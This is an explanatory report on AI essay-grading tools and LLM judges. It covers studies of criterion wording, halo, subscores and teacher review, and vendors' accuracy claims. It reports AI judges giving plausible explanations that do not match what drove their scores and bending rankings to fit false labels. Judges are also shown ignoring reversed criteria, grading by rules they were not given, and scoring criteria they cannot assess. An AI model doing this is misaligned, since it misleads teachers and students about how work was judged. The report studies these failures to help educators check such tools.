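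Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern about wording in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a small program to predict an AI judge's pass or fail verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, and it did better than chance on both health and research questions. This could be harmless, because some criteria are harder to meet. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose.

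The researchers therefore also reversed the meaning of the criteria while keeping the answers the same, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs when the answers came from one model, and in 32.2% when they came from another. When they reversed the answers instead, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, and another language model wrote the reversed versions, so some of them may have been faulty. A leading model would probably do much better. Still, a teacher can try the same test on her own tool. If an essay gets the same score for "uses accurate dates" and "uses inaccurate dates", she shouldn't rely on either score.

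Wording can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models decide whether answers to 600 questions were correct. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but design choices rarely affected their accuracy. If a teacher rewrites a criterion and the marks fall, she may think the tool is now grading more accurately, when it has only become stricter.

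### A comment for every score

A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any score, and the explanation may not reflect what the score depended on. Even so, a comment beside a score can make the score look well founded. If the history teacher reads that an essay "uses relevant evidence but could explain the alliance system more fully", she may assume that this is why the essay got a 3.

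*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined this with document summaries. AI judges ranked two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences, and explained their choice. Across trials, the summaries had no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or a meaningless official-looking badge. The summaries themselves never changed, so a judge that relied only on the text should have given much the same ranking and explanation each time.

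The researchers found that the labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' rankings and explanations. They also checked whether the explanations changed to fit a false label when the ranking stayed the same. Student work has labels too, such as a file name or a heading that reads "final draft", but the study didn't test how much these affect grading.

Judges were much less sensitive to the labels when they had to collect evidence before scoring. They wrote notes on each criterion, with passages from the source, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not change. A grading tool that worked like this would at least give the teacher specific passages to look at. If the criterion is historical accuracy, though, a quotation from the essay shows only that the student made a claim, not that it is true.

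### Halo: one impression in several rows

Halo is the tendency of one overall impression to affect the scores on separate criteria. For example, a judge impressed by an essay's polished style may also give it higher marks for evidence. Similar scores across criteria do not prove halo, because students who organise their essays well often use evidence well too.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and methods fixed before the data were collected. The audit covered twelve AI judges from four providers and 2,377 essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored on five criteria, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection. The judges scored each essay at least three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English essays. The audit also examined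 severity, consistency and the effects of model updates.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. If the model predicts 120 points on all five criteria for an essay but a judge gives 160 on each, the judge seems to have formed an unusually good impression of the essay and applied it to every criterion. The difference between an actual score and the predicted one is called a residual, and the halo figure is the average correlation between residuals on different criteria. If it is near zero, a surprisingly high score on one criterion doesn't make a surprisingly high score on another more likely.

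On the Brazilian essays, the AI judges' average was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The combined figure for trained human raters was 0.148. The difference of 0.116 was just above the pre-registered threshold of 0.10, which suggested that AI judges had more halo than people.

But the human figure came from the English essays, which had a different rubric. Sunkavalli therefore had AI judges score two sets of English essays on the criteria the human raters had used, and analysed all the scores together, which reversed the result.

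| Essays | AI judges: range | AI judges: median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the extra check came after the first result was known. The results also depend on which raters are analysed together. The human raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the AI judges were included.

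So the audit doesn't show that AI judges are worse than teachers in this respect, but the halo effect is still a problem for anyone reading the results. If an essay gets a 4 in three rows, the teacher may think three separate assessments agree, when all three scores may reflect one overall judgment.

Vendors can reduce halo by asking the model about each criterion separately. In a later, exploratory test, Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on the Brazilian essays. The median halo figure fell by almost half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. With this method, a five-criterion rubric takes five requests per essay instead of one. A teacher usually can't see which method her tool uses.

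Even with separate requests, a score may not measure the quality it is named after. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) had three models score 140 English essays, nearly all by learners in Asia, on ten qualities, with a separate prompt for each, and compared the results with reference scores based on twelve trained raters. GPT-4.1's scores for "willingness to communicate" had a rank correlation of only 0.340 with the reference scores for that quality, while its overall scores for the same essays had a correlation of 0.910 with those reference scores. The overall score was therefore a much better guide to a learner's willingness to communicate than the score with that name.

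The human raters hardly separated the two either, since the reference scores for willingness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.976. On other tests, the models' separate scores contained useful information. Bannò and colleagues tested how well each model identified a learner's relative weaknesses, using a measure on which random guessing scores about 12. GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 and a single human rater 31.4. For relative strengths, the human rater was slightly ahead, with 34.6 to GPT-4.1's 32.0.

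### When a separate score is worth showing

Testing organisations faced a similar problem long before language models, because schools and students wanted subscores, which are separate scores for parts of a test. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding whether to report them. Put simply, a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the student's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the student would get over many equivalent tests.

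Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the calculation. It uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the true subscores)

A value of 0 means that the prediction is no better than giving every student the average, and 1 means that it is perfect.

Suppose the PRMSE for "use of evidence" is 0.60 when the prediction comes from the subscore and 0.72 when it comes from the total. If the variance of the true subscores is 100, the average squared errors are 40 and 28, so the typical errors are about 6.3 and 5.3 marks. The total is a better guide to the student's use of evidence than the subscore is, so the subscore should not be shown. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) expresses the same rule as a ratio, and a subscore with a ratio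 below 1 is less useful than the total. Here the ratio is 0.60 / 0.72, or about 0.83.

Many professionally designed subscores fail this test. Sinharay and colleagues report the results of an exam for future primary-school teachers, with 30 questions in each subject.

| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Worth showing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
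| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

They also cite a survey of 25 tests in which 16 had no subscore worth reporting. Poor subscores can lead to bad advice. When the researchers made shorter versions of the teachers' exam, with ten questions per subject, 384 people looked strong in mathematics and weak in science. On an equivalent version, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. The others might have spent time on extra science lessons because of a difference that didn't appear on the second version.

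A vendor could apply Haberman's rule to an AI grading tool. The vendor would need trusted human scores for each criterion, because a tool can be consistently wrong. It could then check whether the tool's criterion score or its total score predicted the human scores better. GPT-4.1's willingness score would clearly fail, since squaring its correlations gives rough PRMSE values of 0.12 for the separate score and 0.83 for the overall one.

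*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* gives another reason to make this comparison, since the models it tested agreed with human markers better on one overall score than on separate criteria. However, a small sample may not settle a close case. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method, though still widely used, doesn't account for chance differences between samples. Instead of showing a weak subscore as it is or hiding it, a tool can also report a weighted average of the subscore and the total. On the teachers' exam, this average predicted all four true subscores better than either the subscore or the total did alone.

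### A criterion that the essay cannot show

Some criteria depend on information the tool never receives. Suppose the history teacher asks for a second draft and adds a criterion for improvement. She uploads only the new draft, and the tool returns these scores for one student.

| Criterion | What a marker needs | What the tool has | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The essay | The essay | 3 |
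| Use of evidence | The essay | The essay | 4 |
| Historical accuracy | The essay and reliable facts to check it against | The essay and whatever the model learned in training | 3 |
| Improvement since the last draft | Both drafts | The new draft only | 4 |

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for AI judges, lists verifiability as one of the main properties of a good rubric, meaning that markers can assess each criterion independently and get reproducible results. The teacher can assess improvement because she has read both drafts. The tool has nothing to compare, but its output format may still require a number, and the model can easily add a comment such as "the argument is now more clearly developed".

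The score may then reflect only how good the new draft is. A student who turned a failing essay into a decent one could get a 2 for improvement, while a classmate who handed in the same excellent essay twice could get a 5. If the tool accepts more than one file, the teacher could fix this by uploading both drafts, but she would first have to realise that the tool needed the old one.

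## What vendors' guidance and accuracy figures tell users

The history teacher's screen doesn't show which criteria the tool judges well, so she may turn to what the vendor publishes. In their help pages, vendors tend to attribute accurate scores to clear instructions. They often promise on product pages that the tool can handle any assignment, and their accuracy figures are mostly for whole-essay scores or scores on an official exam rubric. A teacher who has written her own criterion will find little in this material about how well the tool judges it.

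### "The AI Judges What You Tell It to Judge"

Teachers commonly worry that an AI judge will prefer "well-written nonsense" to a clumsier essay that gets its facts right. No More Marking responds on a help page, last updated on 9 September 2025, under the heading "The AI Judges What You Tell It to Judge". The company describes the AI as a system that follows instructions and has no biases of its own. The company says that if a teacher asks only about the quality of writing, the AI will consider only things like grammar, structure and style. If she adds "knowledge accuracy" to her criteria, the company says, the AI is "very effective at identifying and assessing the factual content".

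The company also advises teachers to paste in broad assessment objectives and avoid lists of facts that students must mention, because a list rewards name-dropping and can penalise a good essay that takes a different approach. But the page doesn't identify any criterion that the AI judges badly, so a teacher who gets a strange result will probably blame her own wording.

Other vendors offer similar explanations. CoGrader writes in its 2026 article *The Research Behind AI Grading* that accuracy "depends heavily on rubric clarity". Grammarly's undated *AI Grader user guide* is for students checking their own drafts. It tells them that more specific criteria will produce more specific feedback, but specific feedback can still be wrong.

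Wording matters, but it can't do everything these vendors suggest. A full rubric lowered the Llama model's agreement with human markers on the learners' essays, and no wording can replace a first draft that the tool never received. GPT-6.1-sol also often picked winners by rules it hadn't been given.

### The Battle of Hastings experiment

No More Marking later ran an experiment that bears on its own advice. In autumn 2025, just over 4,000 students at 25 schools took part in its first national history assessment, according to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* (November 2025). The students, who were in Year 7 and aged 11 or 12, answered the question "Why did William win the Battle of Hastings?", which appears in No More Marking's *What makes a good history essay?* Both teachers and AI judges made the comparative judgements that produced the scores.

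No More Marking described the experiment in early 2026 in *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)*. The company had an AI pick out every factual claim in a sample of the essays and assess whether it was true. Staff reviewed the resulting "truth scores" and thought they were broadly correct. They expected a weak positive correlation between the truth scores and the essays' overall scores but found a negative one, meaning that essays with more false statements got higher overall scores on average.

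The company attributes this to students who write more, and attempt more, having more chances to make mistakes. One of the highest-scoring essays dated the battle to February 1066 instead of October and overstated how weak Harold's army was. One of the lowest-scoring essays had no factual errors but broke off mid-sentence. The teachers and the AI both ranked the first essay above the second. No More Marking had seen a similar pattern in writing assessments long before it used AI, so it doesn't regard this as an AI problem.

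"Historical accuracy" could refer to the number of errors, the percentage of claims that are correct, or the number of correct facts, and these measures can rank students differently. Suppose one student makes 30 factual claims and gets 3 wrong, while another makes 5 and gets them all right. The second student has fewer errors and a higher percentage of correct claims (100% against 90%), but the first has more correct facts (27 against 5). One reader of the post suggested giving credit for correct facts and ignoring errors, which would favour the first student.

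No More Marking advises teachers not to use essays to test facts. Under a strict rubric, a student who gives the wrong date for a battle may lose marks, while a student who doesn't know the date can avoid the penalty by leaving it out. Strict rubrics also encourage short, cautious essays. The company recommends a separate quiz in which everyone answers the same questions. It suspects that the student who gave the wrong date would do better on such a quiz than the one who left it out, but admits it can't prove this.

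The experiment supports part of the help page. An AI whose only job was to find false claims did it fairly well, at least according to the company's staff. But the experiment doesn't test the page's main claim, that adding accuracy to the criteria makes an AI judge consider accuracy. To test that, the company could ask AI judges to rank the same essays with and without an accuracy criterion, then see which ranking matched the truth scores better. The post includes no such comparison. It also leaves out the AI judges' criteria, the number of essays and the size of the correlation, so the negative relationship could be strong or very weak.

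The experiment shows that a high overall score is poor evidence that an essay is accurate. This matters for custom tasks, where No More Marking uses the teacher's criteria to set the categories in the feedback reports, but the judging produces one ranking of whole essays. A teacher who adds "historical accuracy" can't tell from that ranking whether it made any difference. The company's two pieces of advice are compatible, since the help page also discourages lists of required facts. But a teacher who reads only the help page will learn that she can add accuracy to the criteria without learning that the company would prefer she set a quiz.

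### How often AI and human judges agree

No More Marking also publishes figures for how often its AI judges choose the same essay as a human. In *The black box of AI assessment* (25 April 2026), Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Chris Wheadon, its chief executive, put this at 82–83% for creative writing, compared with about 85% for two humans. The figure comes from an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing, which the company described in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* in October 2025.

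Choosing between two essays by coin flip would match a human's choice half the time. To correct for this, the table converts each of the company's agreement rates, a, to (a − 0.5) / 0.5, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Work | Judges | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Two humans | 85% | 0.70 |
| Creative writing | AI and human | 82–83% | 0.64 to 0.66 |
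| Year 7 history essays | AI and human | 77% | 0.54 |
| Magazine articles by one class | AI and teacher | 62% | 0.24 |

The company reported the history figure in its November 2025 update and called it "still not bad". Without a figure for two history teachers, it isn't clear whether the AI was worse at judging history or history essays are harder for anyone to rank.

The last row comes from a custom task, so it is the closest to the history teacher's situation. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* (2026), an English teacher used the system with 26 Year 9 students and made 26 of the judgements herself. She and the AI agreed on 62% of them, or about 16. Choosing at random would produce at least that much agreement about one time in six, so the sample is too small to show whether the AI shared her standards. The company points out that the students were of similar ability and that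 most disagreements were minor, and the teacher was happy with the scores.

The case study also gives a reliability of 0.88 for the judging as a whole. The AI made about nine-tenths of the judgements, so this figure mainly reflects how consistent its decisions are with each other, even if it looks much better than 62%. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves warn that an AI could be highly reliable while measuring only essay length.

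Their post offers other evidence of validity. The AI's scores rise with age along the curve researchers expect, and students' scores on successive assessments correlate about as well when AI does the judging as when humans do. They list work still to be done, including on unusual answers, comparisons with outside tests and attempts to trick the AI. All the evidence concerns writing, but the post ends by inviting teachers to try the system on essays "in any subject".

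No More Marking gives parents less detail. In a guide updated on 16 June 2026, it tells them that AI and human judges agree 80–85% of the time, "the exact same as human-to-human agreement". The April post reported slightly higher agreement between humans, and the 77% figure for history is below that range. The guide doesn't break the figure down by subject.

### General warnings and specific ones

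A warning is most useful to the history teacher if it identifies the rubric row she should mark herself. NoRedInk, a writing platform for schools, comes close to this on an undated help page. Its grading assistant works with a fixed list of rubrics, though teachers can write their own essay prompts. NoRedInk says of the assistant, "we expect it to make mistakes!" It also explains that the assistant can't detect bold, italics or underlining, and tells teachers to evaluate for themselves any criteria that depend on formatting.

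This limit is easy to identify because the software never receives the formatting. NoRedInk doesn't say whether the assistant judges evidence better than organisation, and it describes its testing as rigorous without giving any results. Still, a teacher who reads the page knows what to do about formatting criteria. Instructure's statement that its Canvas feature doesn't verify factual claims is similarly useful for a criterion such as historical accuracy.

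Writable, a writing tool from the publisher HMH, gives a more general warning. The journalist Todd Feathers tried it for *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*. Before the first score appeared, he saw a pop-up warning against trusting the algorithm completely or simply passing its grades on to students. That is good advice, but it applies equally to every score in every row, so it can't help teachers decide where to spend their time.

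Writable's help page has the same problem. Writable offers AI grades on "any assignment and rubric with some limitations", and the limitations include work that students complete in graphic organisers (diagrams for planning an essay). These limits concern the kind of submission, and a teacher could easily take them to mean that everything else works. HMH's product page goes further, describing the draft scores as "available for any assignment without setup". With the older systems, somebody could check the scores against human marks during setup.

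Feathers ran 100 essays by American school students through the free versions of Writable and Grammarly. Expert human graders had already scored them from 1 to 6. For two essays that both got a 2 from the humans, the tools gave opposite verdicts:

| Essay | Human graders | Grammarly | Writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 out of 6 | 25 out of 100 | 12.06 out of 18 (67%) |
| Second | 2 out of 6 | 73 out of 100 | 6.96 out of 18 (39%) |

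These were striking examples from a small test. Both tools' average scores mostly rose with the human scores, but individual scores varied widely among essays that human graders had rated the same.

Grammarly's guide gives students two messages that are hard to reconcile. It says the tool "can assess any kind of writing assignment across disciplines" and shows them a "predicted assignment grade". Further down, in the answers to common questions, it tells them not to treat the grade as a direct prediction of what their professor will give. The educational publisher McGraw Hill avoids this conflict by claiming less. Its *Activate the Actively Learn Writing Assistant* describes a tool that gives feedback related to a rubric but is "not intended to be used as a grading tool".

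### Creativity, communication and critical thinking

Vendors also make claims about qualities much harder to define than historical accuracy. In an article from 17 September 2025, EssayGrader (2025) says that its grader understands context, creativity and nuance. As evidence, it reports that teachers find the feedback "eerily accurate" because it recognises creativity and insight. CoGrader, however, states in its research article that AI grading "struggles with creative or unconventional work outside the rubric". EssayGrader adds that teachers' judgement remains essential for highly creative work, but it gives no figures for creativity that would help a teacher decide between the two accounts.

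CoGrader isn't entirely consistent either. It invites teachers to "remove human biases from the equation" on an undated product page, but warns in the research article that AI can reproduce biases from its training data and that some systems mirror existing gaps in the scores of English learners.

Some companies plan to rate students' behaviour as well as their written work. The 74's news report *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (9 September 2026) describes the plans of Legend.org, which bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium in July. The consortium's 400 schools use report cards that can include communication, collaboration and critical thinking. Legend.org's co-founder, Matt Sornson, told the reporter that AI could assess communication from recorded presentations, using tone of voice, posture and eye contact.

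Even if software measured eye contact very consistently, eye contact wouldn't be a valid measure of communication, because a student can look at the camera throughout a confusing talk or explain something well while looking at the floor. Educators and researchers are still developing the indicators for these skills, according to the report, so nobody yet knows how accurate the ratings will be. Sornson says that AI will make only a first pass and that teachers will choose the final grade. He also says AI would judge only the technical aspects of art, not whether a piece is "good", but the qualities he lists include originality.

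### Accuracy figures that are hard to interpret

In its article, EssayGrader also says that its grades "differed by less than 4% from human grading" in a study of more than 1,000 essays, and that this makes it the most accurate grader on the market. The article doesn't link to the study or give the scoring scale, the subjects or the criteria.

It also doesn't explain what differed by 4%. If this was the gap between the average human grade and the average AI grade, even the reversed tool from the first section would have a gap of zero. If it was the typical gap on each essay, the figure is more informative, but the lazy tool could also achieve it in a class where the marks are close together.

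CoGrader has used agreement figures from other systems. Its undated product page *What Is an Automated Essay Grader?* says modern graders agree with trained humans 80 to 95% of the time, citing ETS research on e-rater, a University of Akron study and reporting from the Hechinger Report. But e-rater scored only a fixed set of features, so its results don't measure how well a language model applies a new criterion written by a teacher. On the same page, CoGrader advertises "Every criteria graded separately" and lets teachers upload their own rubrics, but gives no agreement figure for any single criterion.

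The meaning of "agree" is also unclear. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, covered a 2024 study by Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine. In one batch of 943 essays, ChatGPT came within one point of the human score 89% of the time, which fits CoGrader's range. But it matched the human score exactly only about 40% of the time, while two humans matched each other about half the time. Tate advises schools to ask vendors for both figures, according to FutureEd, an education policy centre.

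### What "within one point" means

CoGrader has since published results for one of its own products. In a press release of 9 November 2026, published in EdTech Chronicle as *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), it reported a test on 1,764 answers from STAAR, the Texas state exams. The tool scored 98.3% of them within one point of the official score from the Texas Education Agency (TEA).

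How impressive this is depends on the scale. The test included short answers and essays. Texas scores short answers on 1- or 2-point rubrics and essays on a 5-point rubric, according to CoGrader's *STAAR TEKS Grading*. On a scale from 0 to 2, a tool that gives every response a 1 is always within one point of the human score, so it achieves 100% agreement within one point regardless of what students wrote. The table shows how well a fixed score does on other scales if the human scores are spread evenly across the levels.

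| Scale | Fixed answer | Human scores within one point | Agreement within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 100% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 100% |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 0 to 5 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 49, 50, 51 | about 3% |

CoGrader gives separate figures of 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays. If s is the share of short answers, then

99.7s + 96.0(1 − s) = 98.3

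so s is about 0.62. Roughly six in ten of the responses therefore came from the part of the test where a fixed answer can't fail. If the essay scores fell evenly from 0 to 5, a tool that gave every short answer a 1 and every essay a 3 would get about 81% overall.

The 96.0% for essays is well above what a fixed answer would probably achieve, but an essay score also has two parts. Texas gives 0 to 3 points for organisation and development of ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, according to EssayGrader's *STAAR Writing Rubric Overview*. The press release has no separate figures for the two parts, so opposite errors could cancel out in the total.

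A better sign is that CoGrader's tool gave exactly the official score on 80.4% of responses, which the company compares with 63–75% for two trained human raters. Its chief executive, Gil Flores, defends the looser within-one-point measure on the grounds that Texas uses it for its own raters. But a threshold that suits two trained people who have both read the answer can be far too easy for software, which can meet it on short answers by giving everyone the same score.

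Even the 80.4% is hard to apply to a normal class, because CoGrader took the responses from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials. Texas builds its practice sets for raters from approved "anchor" responses, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Officials have chosen and discussed these examples to show what each score means, so they may be easier to score than the essays a teacher collects. Their official scores are also more settled than a single rater's opinion, which would make it easier for the tool to match them than for two raters working separately to match each other.

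The test may also overlap with the tool's own reference material. CoGrader's tool uses the published scoring guides for calibration, and the company took some of the test responses from scoring guides. If the tool had access to some of the same responses and scores during the test, the result would be too high. CoGrader doesn't state in the press release whether it kept the test responses separate from the reference material.

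The test is still much better evidence than a figure from someone else's system, and a Texas teacher who uses the state rubric can learn something from it. The history teacher can learn very little from it about her own criterion, because the tool applied the state's rubric even when it graded answers from US history exams.

Teaching Lab Studio's undated post *EnlightenAI just made a huge breakthrough in AI grading accuracy* shows how different a result can look depending on the measure. EnlightenAI, another grading tool, scored 437 pieces of student work on a scale from 0 to 4.

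| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Within one point of the human score | 98% |
| Exactly the human score | 53% |
| QWK | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa (exact agreement, corrected for chance) | 0.33 |

All four describe the same scores. At least three-quarters of the human scores were 2 or higher, so a tool that answered 3 every time would have been within one point on at least three-quarters of the work. The post compares the 98% with 74% for trained human graders, but those graders used a six-point scale, where one point is a smaller share of the range. The company recognised this problem and published the two kappa figures to allow a fairer comparison. The tool gave a different score from a teacher nearly half the time, but a reader who saw only the 98% would think that they almost never disagreed.

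### How an average hides a weak criterion

Even exact agreement can mislead if the vendor averages it over a whole rubric. Suppose a tool gives the same score as a trusted marker 90% of the time on organisation, use of evidence, argument and spelling, but only 30% of the time on historical accuracy. The average is

(90 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 30) / 5 = 78%

A tool that agreed 78% of the time on all five criteria would have the same average. With thirty essays, both tools would give about 33 wrong scores out of 150. But the first tool would give 21 of those in the historical accuracy row and 3 in each of the others. If the teacher knew this, she could mark that row herself and remove almost two-thirds of the errors. With the second tool, marking one row would remove only a fifth.

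Learnosity supplies grading software to other education companies. Its *QWK scores*, an undated page about its Feedback Aide product, reports a QWK of 0.93 for 850 essays, each scored on eight criteria for a total of 32 marks. The page adds that criteria like "ideas and elaboration" had a QWK above 0.80, and that criteria like "spelling" scored lower. Unlike most of the other vendors, Learnosity tells customers which kind of criterion to be careful with, but it doesn't say how much lower those criteria scored.

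It could be a lot lower without having much effect on the total. Suppose a tool is good at seven out of eight criteria and gives random scores on the last. The scores on each criterion have a variance of 1. For the human marker, and for the tool on its seven good criteria, 0.8 of this comes from the overall quality of the essay and 0.2 from independent errors, so the two correlate at 0.8. For the totals, this gives

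- variance of the human totals: 8² × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 52.8
- variance of the tool's totals: 7² × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 + 1 = 41.6
- covariance between them: 8 × 7 × 0.8 = 44.8

If the two sets of totals have the same average, the QWK is 2 × 44.8 / (52.8 + 41.6), or about 0.95. If the tool were equally good at all eight criteria, the QWK would be 0.97. Scoring one criterion at random therefore lowers the QWK by only 0.02, because errors on separate criteria partly cancel out, while the essay's overall quality affects the score on every criterion. Real criteria overlap less neatly than this, and the example isn't an estimate of Learnosity's accuracy on spelling.

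A teacher's own test of a tool can mislead her in the same way. CoGrader advises schools to run one of their own class sets through a tool and compare its scores with the ones they would give, because no demo or case study can replace that test. If the history teacher does this but compares only the total marks, she may get a reassuring result even if the tool's scores for historical accuracy are guesses.

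## How teachers respond to scores and warnings

Vendors usually expect a teacher to review the AI's scores, and Canvas requires it. If the history teacher notices that a 3 for historical accuracy should have been a 1, it matters less that nobody told her the tool was weak on that criterion. In experiments, though, reviewers missed many errors, including some obvious ones.

Anchoring and automation bias can both distort a teacher's judgement when she reviews a tool's score. Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgements. If she would have given the essay a 1 on her own, seeing a 3 may lead her to settle on a 2, even if she reads carefully. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for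 the result. Closer checking should reduce automation bias, but the surest way to avoid anchoring is to decide on a score before seeing the tool's.

### When the AI's score comes first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own score.

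| Suggested score | Fair score | Average distance from the fair score, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The raw difference was 0.20 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the "colleague" label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

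An extra 0.30 points on a ten-point scale is a small shift. The larger problem is that teachers only had to count the correct answers, yet their scores were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair score, whoever they thought had suggested the 5. Anchoring is a likely cause, but every teacher saw a 5, so the experiment can't show how they would have scored without it. Some may also have thought the five answers deserved different weights.

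The extra deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that the teachers keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its scores.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had given their scores, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

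The history teacher has a harder job than the Greek teachers did, because nobody has labelled the claims in her essays as true or false and she has thirty essays to grade. Time pressure and fatigue could make her rely more on the tool, or the lack of an obvious answer could make her rely on her own judgement. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a member of the research team says that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

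### When the reviewer scores first

A tool could instead hide its score until the teacher has entered her own. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order with 12 experts, who rated teaching videos rather than student work. The experts scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and use of examples. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention these changes.

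The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors and on 10% of its correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

The tool in the earlier example gave 33 wrong scores out of 150. At these rates, the history teacher would catch about 15 of the 33 and wrongly doubt about 12 of the 117 correct scores. She would miss more than half the errors, and almost half her doubts would be mistaken. Her own rates could be better because she knows her subject and her students, or worse because many of the tool's errors would be smaller than two points.

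After seeing the AI's scores, the experts revised only 21% of their scores where the AI's was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This reluctance to revise did little harm in the experiment because they had already given their own scores, and few of their revisions moved towards a planted error. But in a tool that fills in the rubric first, a teacher who does nothing leaves the AI's score in place, so the same reluctance would preserve the tool's mistakes.

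The experts' scores became slightly more accurate after they saw the AI's unaltered scores, with their average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, and the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference comes only from human scores. No group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's scores, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

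A teacher who scores first could in principle anchor on her own first impression. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial with reviewers of scientific papers, found no sign of this. It compared reviewers who had revised a low first score with reviewers who had never given one. If reviewers had anchored, the second group's scores should have been higher. The chance that a random overall score from the second group was higher than one from the first was 0.505, where 0.5 means no difference.

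Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, propose using AI as a "second grader" after the instructor has marked. They compared human and GPT-4o scores for 70 handwritten exams and suggest re-marking those with unusually large differences. The usual limits are

d ± 1.96s

where d is the average difference between the AI's score and the human's, and s is the standard deviation of the differences. About 5% of exams normally fall outside these limits, so with thirty essays the history teacher would recheck one or two per criterion, however good or bad the tool was. The limits also move with the average, so a tool that took a point off every essay would trigger no extra checks. The method can catch a slip on a single essay, but it won't reveal that a tool is weak on a whole criterion.

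Scoring first also uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. A teacher might accept that for one doubtful criterion, but probably not for all five.

### Teachers who doubt the scores

In the classroom pilot around Puget Sound in Washington State, Tian and colleagues found that teachers valued the AI's written comments but distrusted its scores. One teacher complained that it "took points off for things not in the rubric". The marine biology teacher who had noticed scores out of 20 said the comments were fairly accurate but the scores were inconsistent. An engineering teacher compared the tool to a teaching assistant whose first pass still needed the teacher's final decision.

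Even the comments had a mixed reception. Thirteen of the 19 teachers returned surveys, and 57% of the responses described the feedback as clear and useful to the teacher, the students or both. Another 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading.

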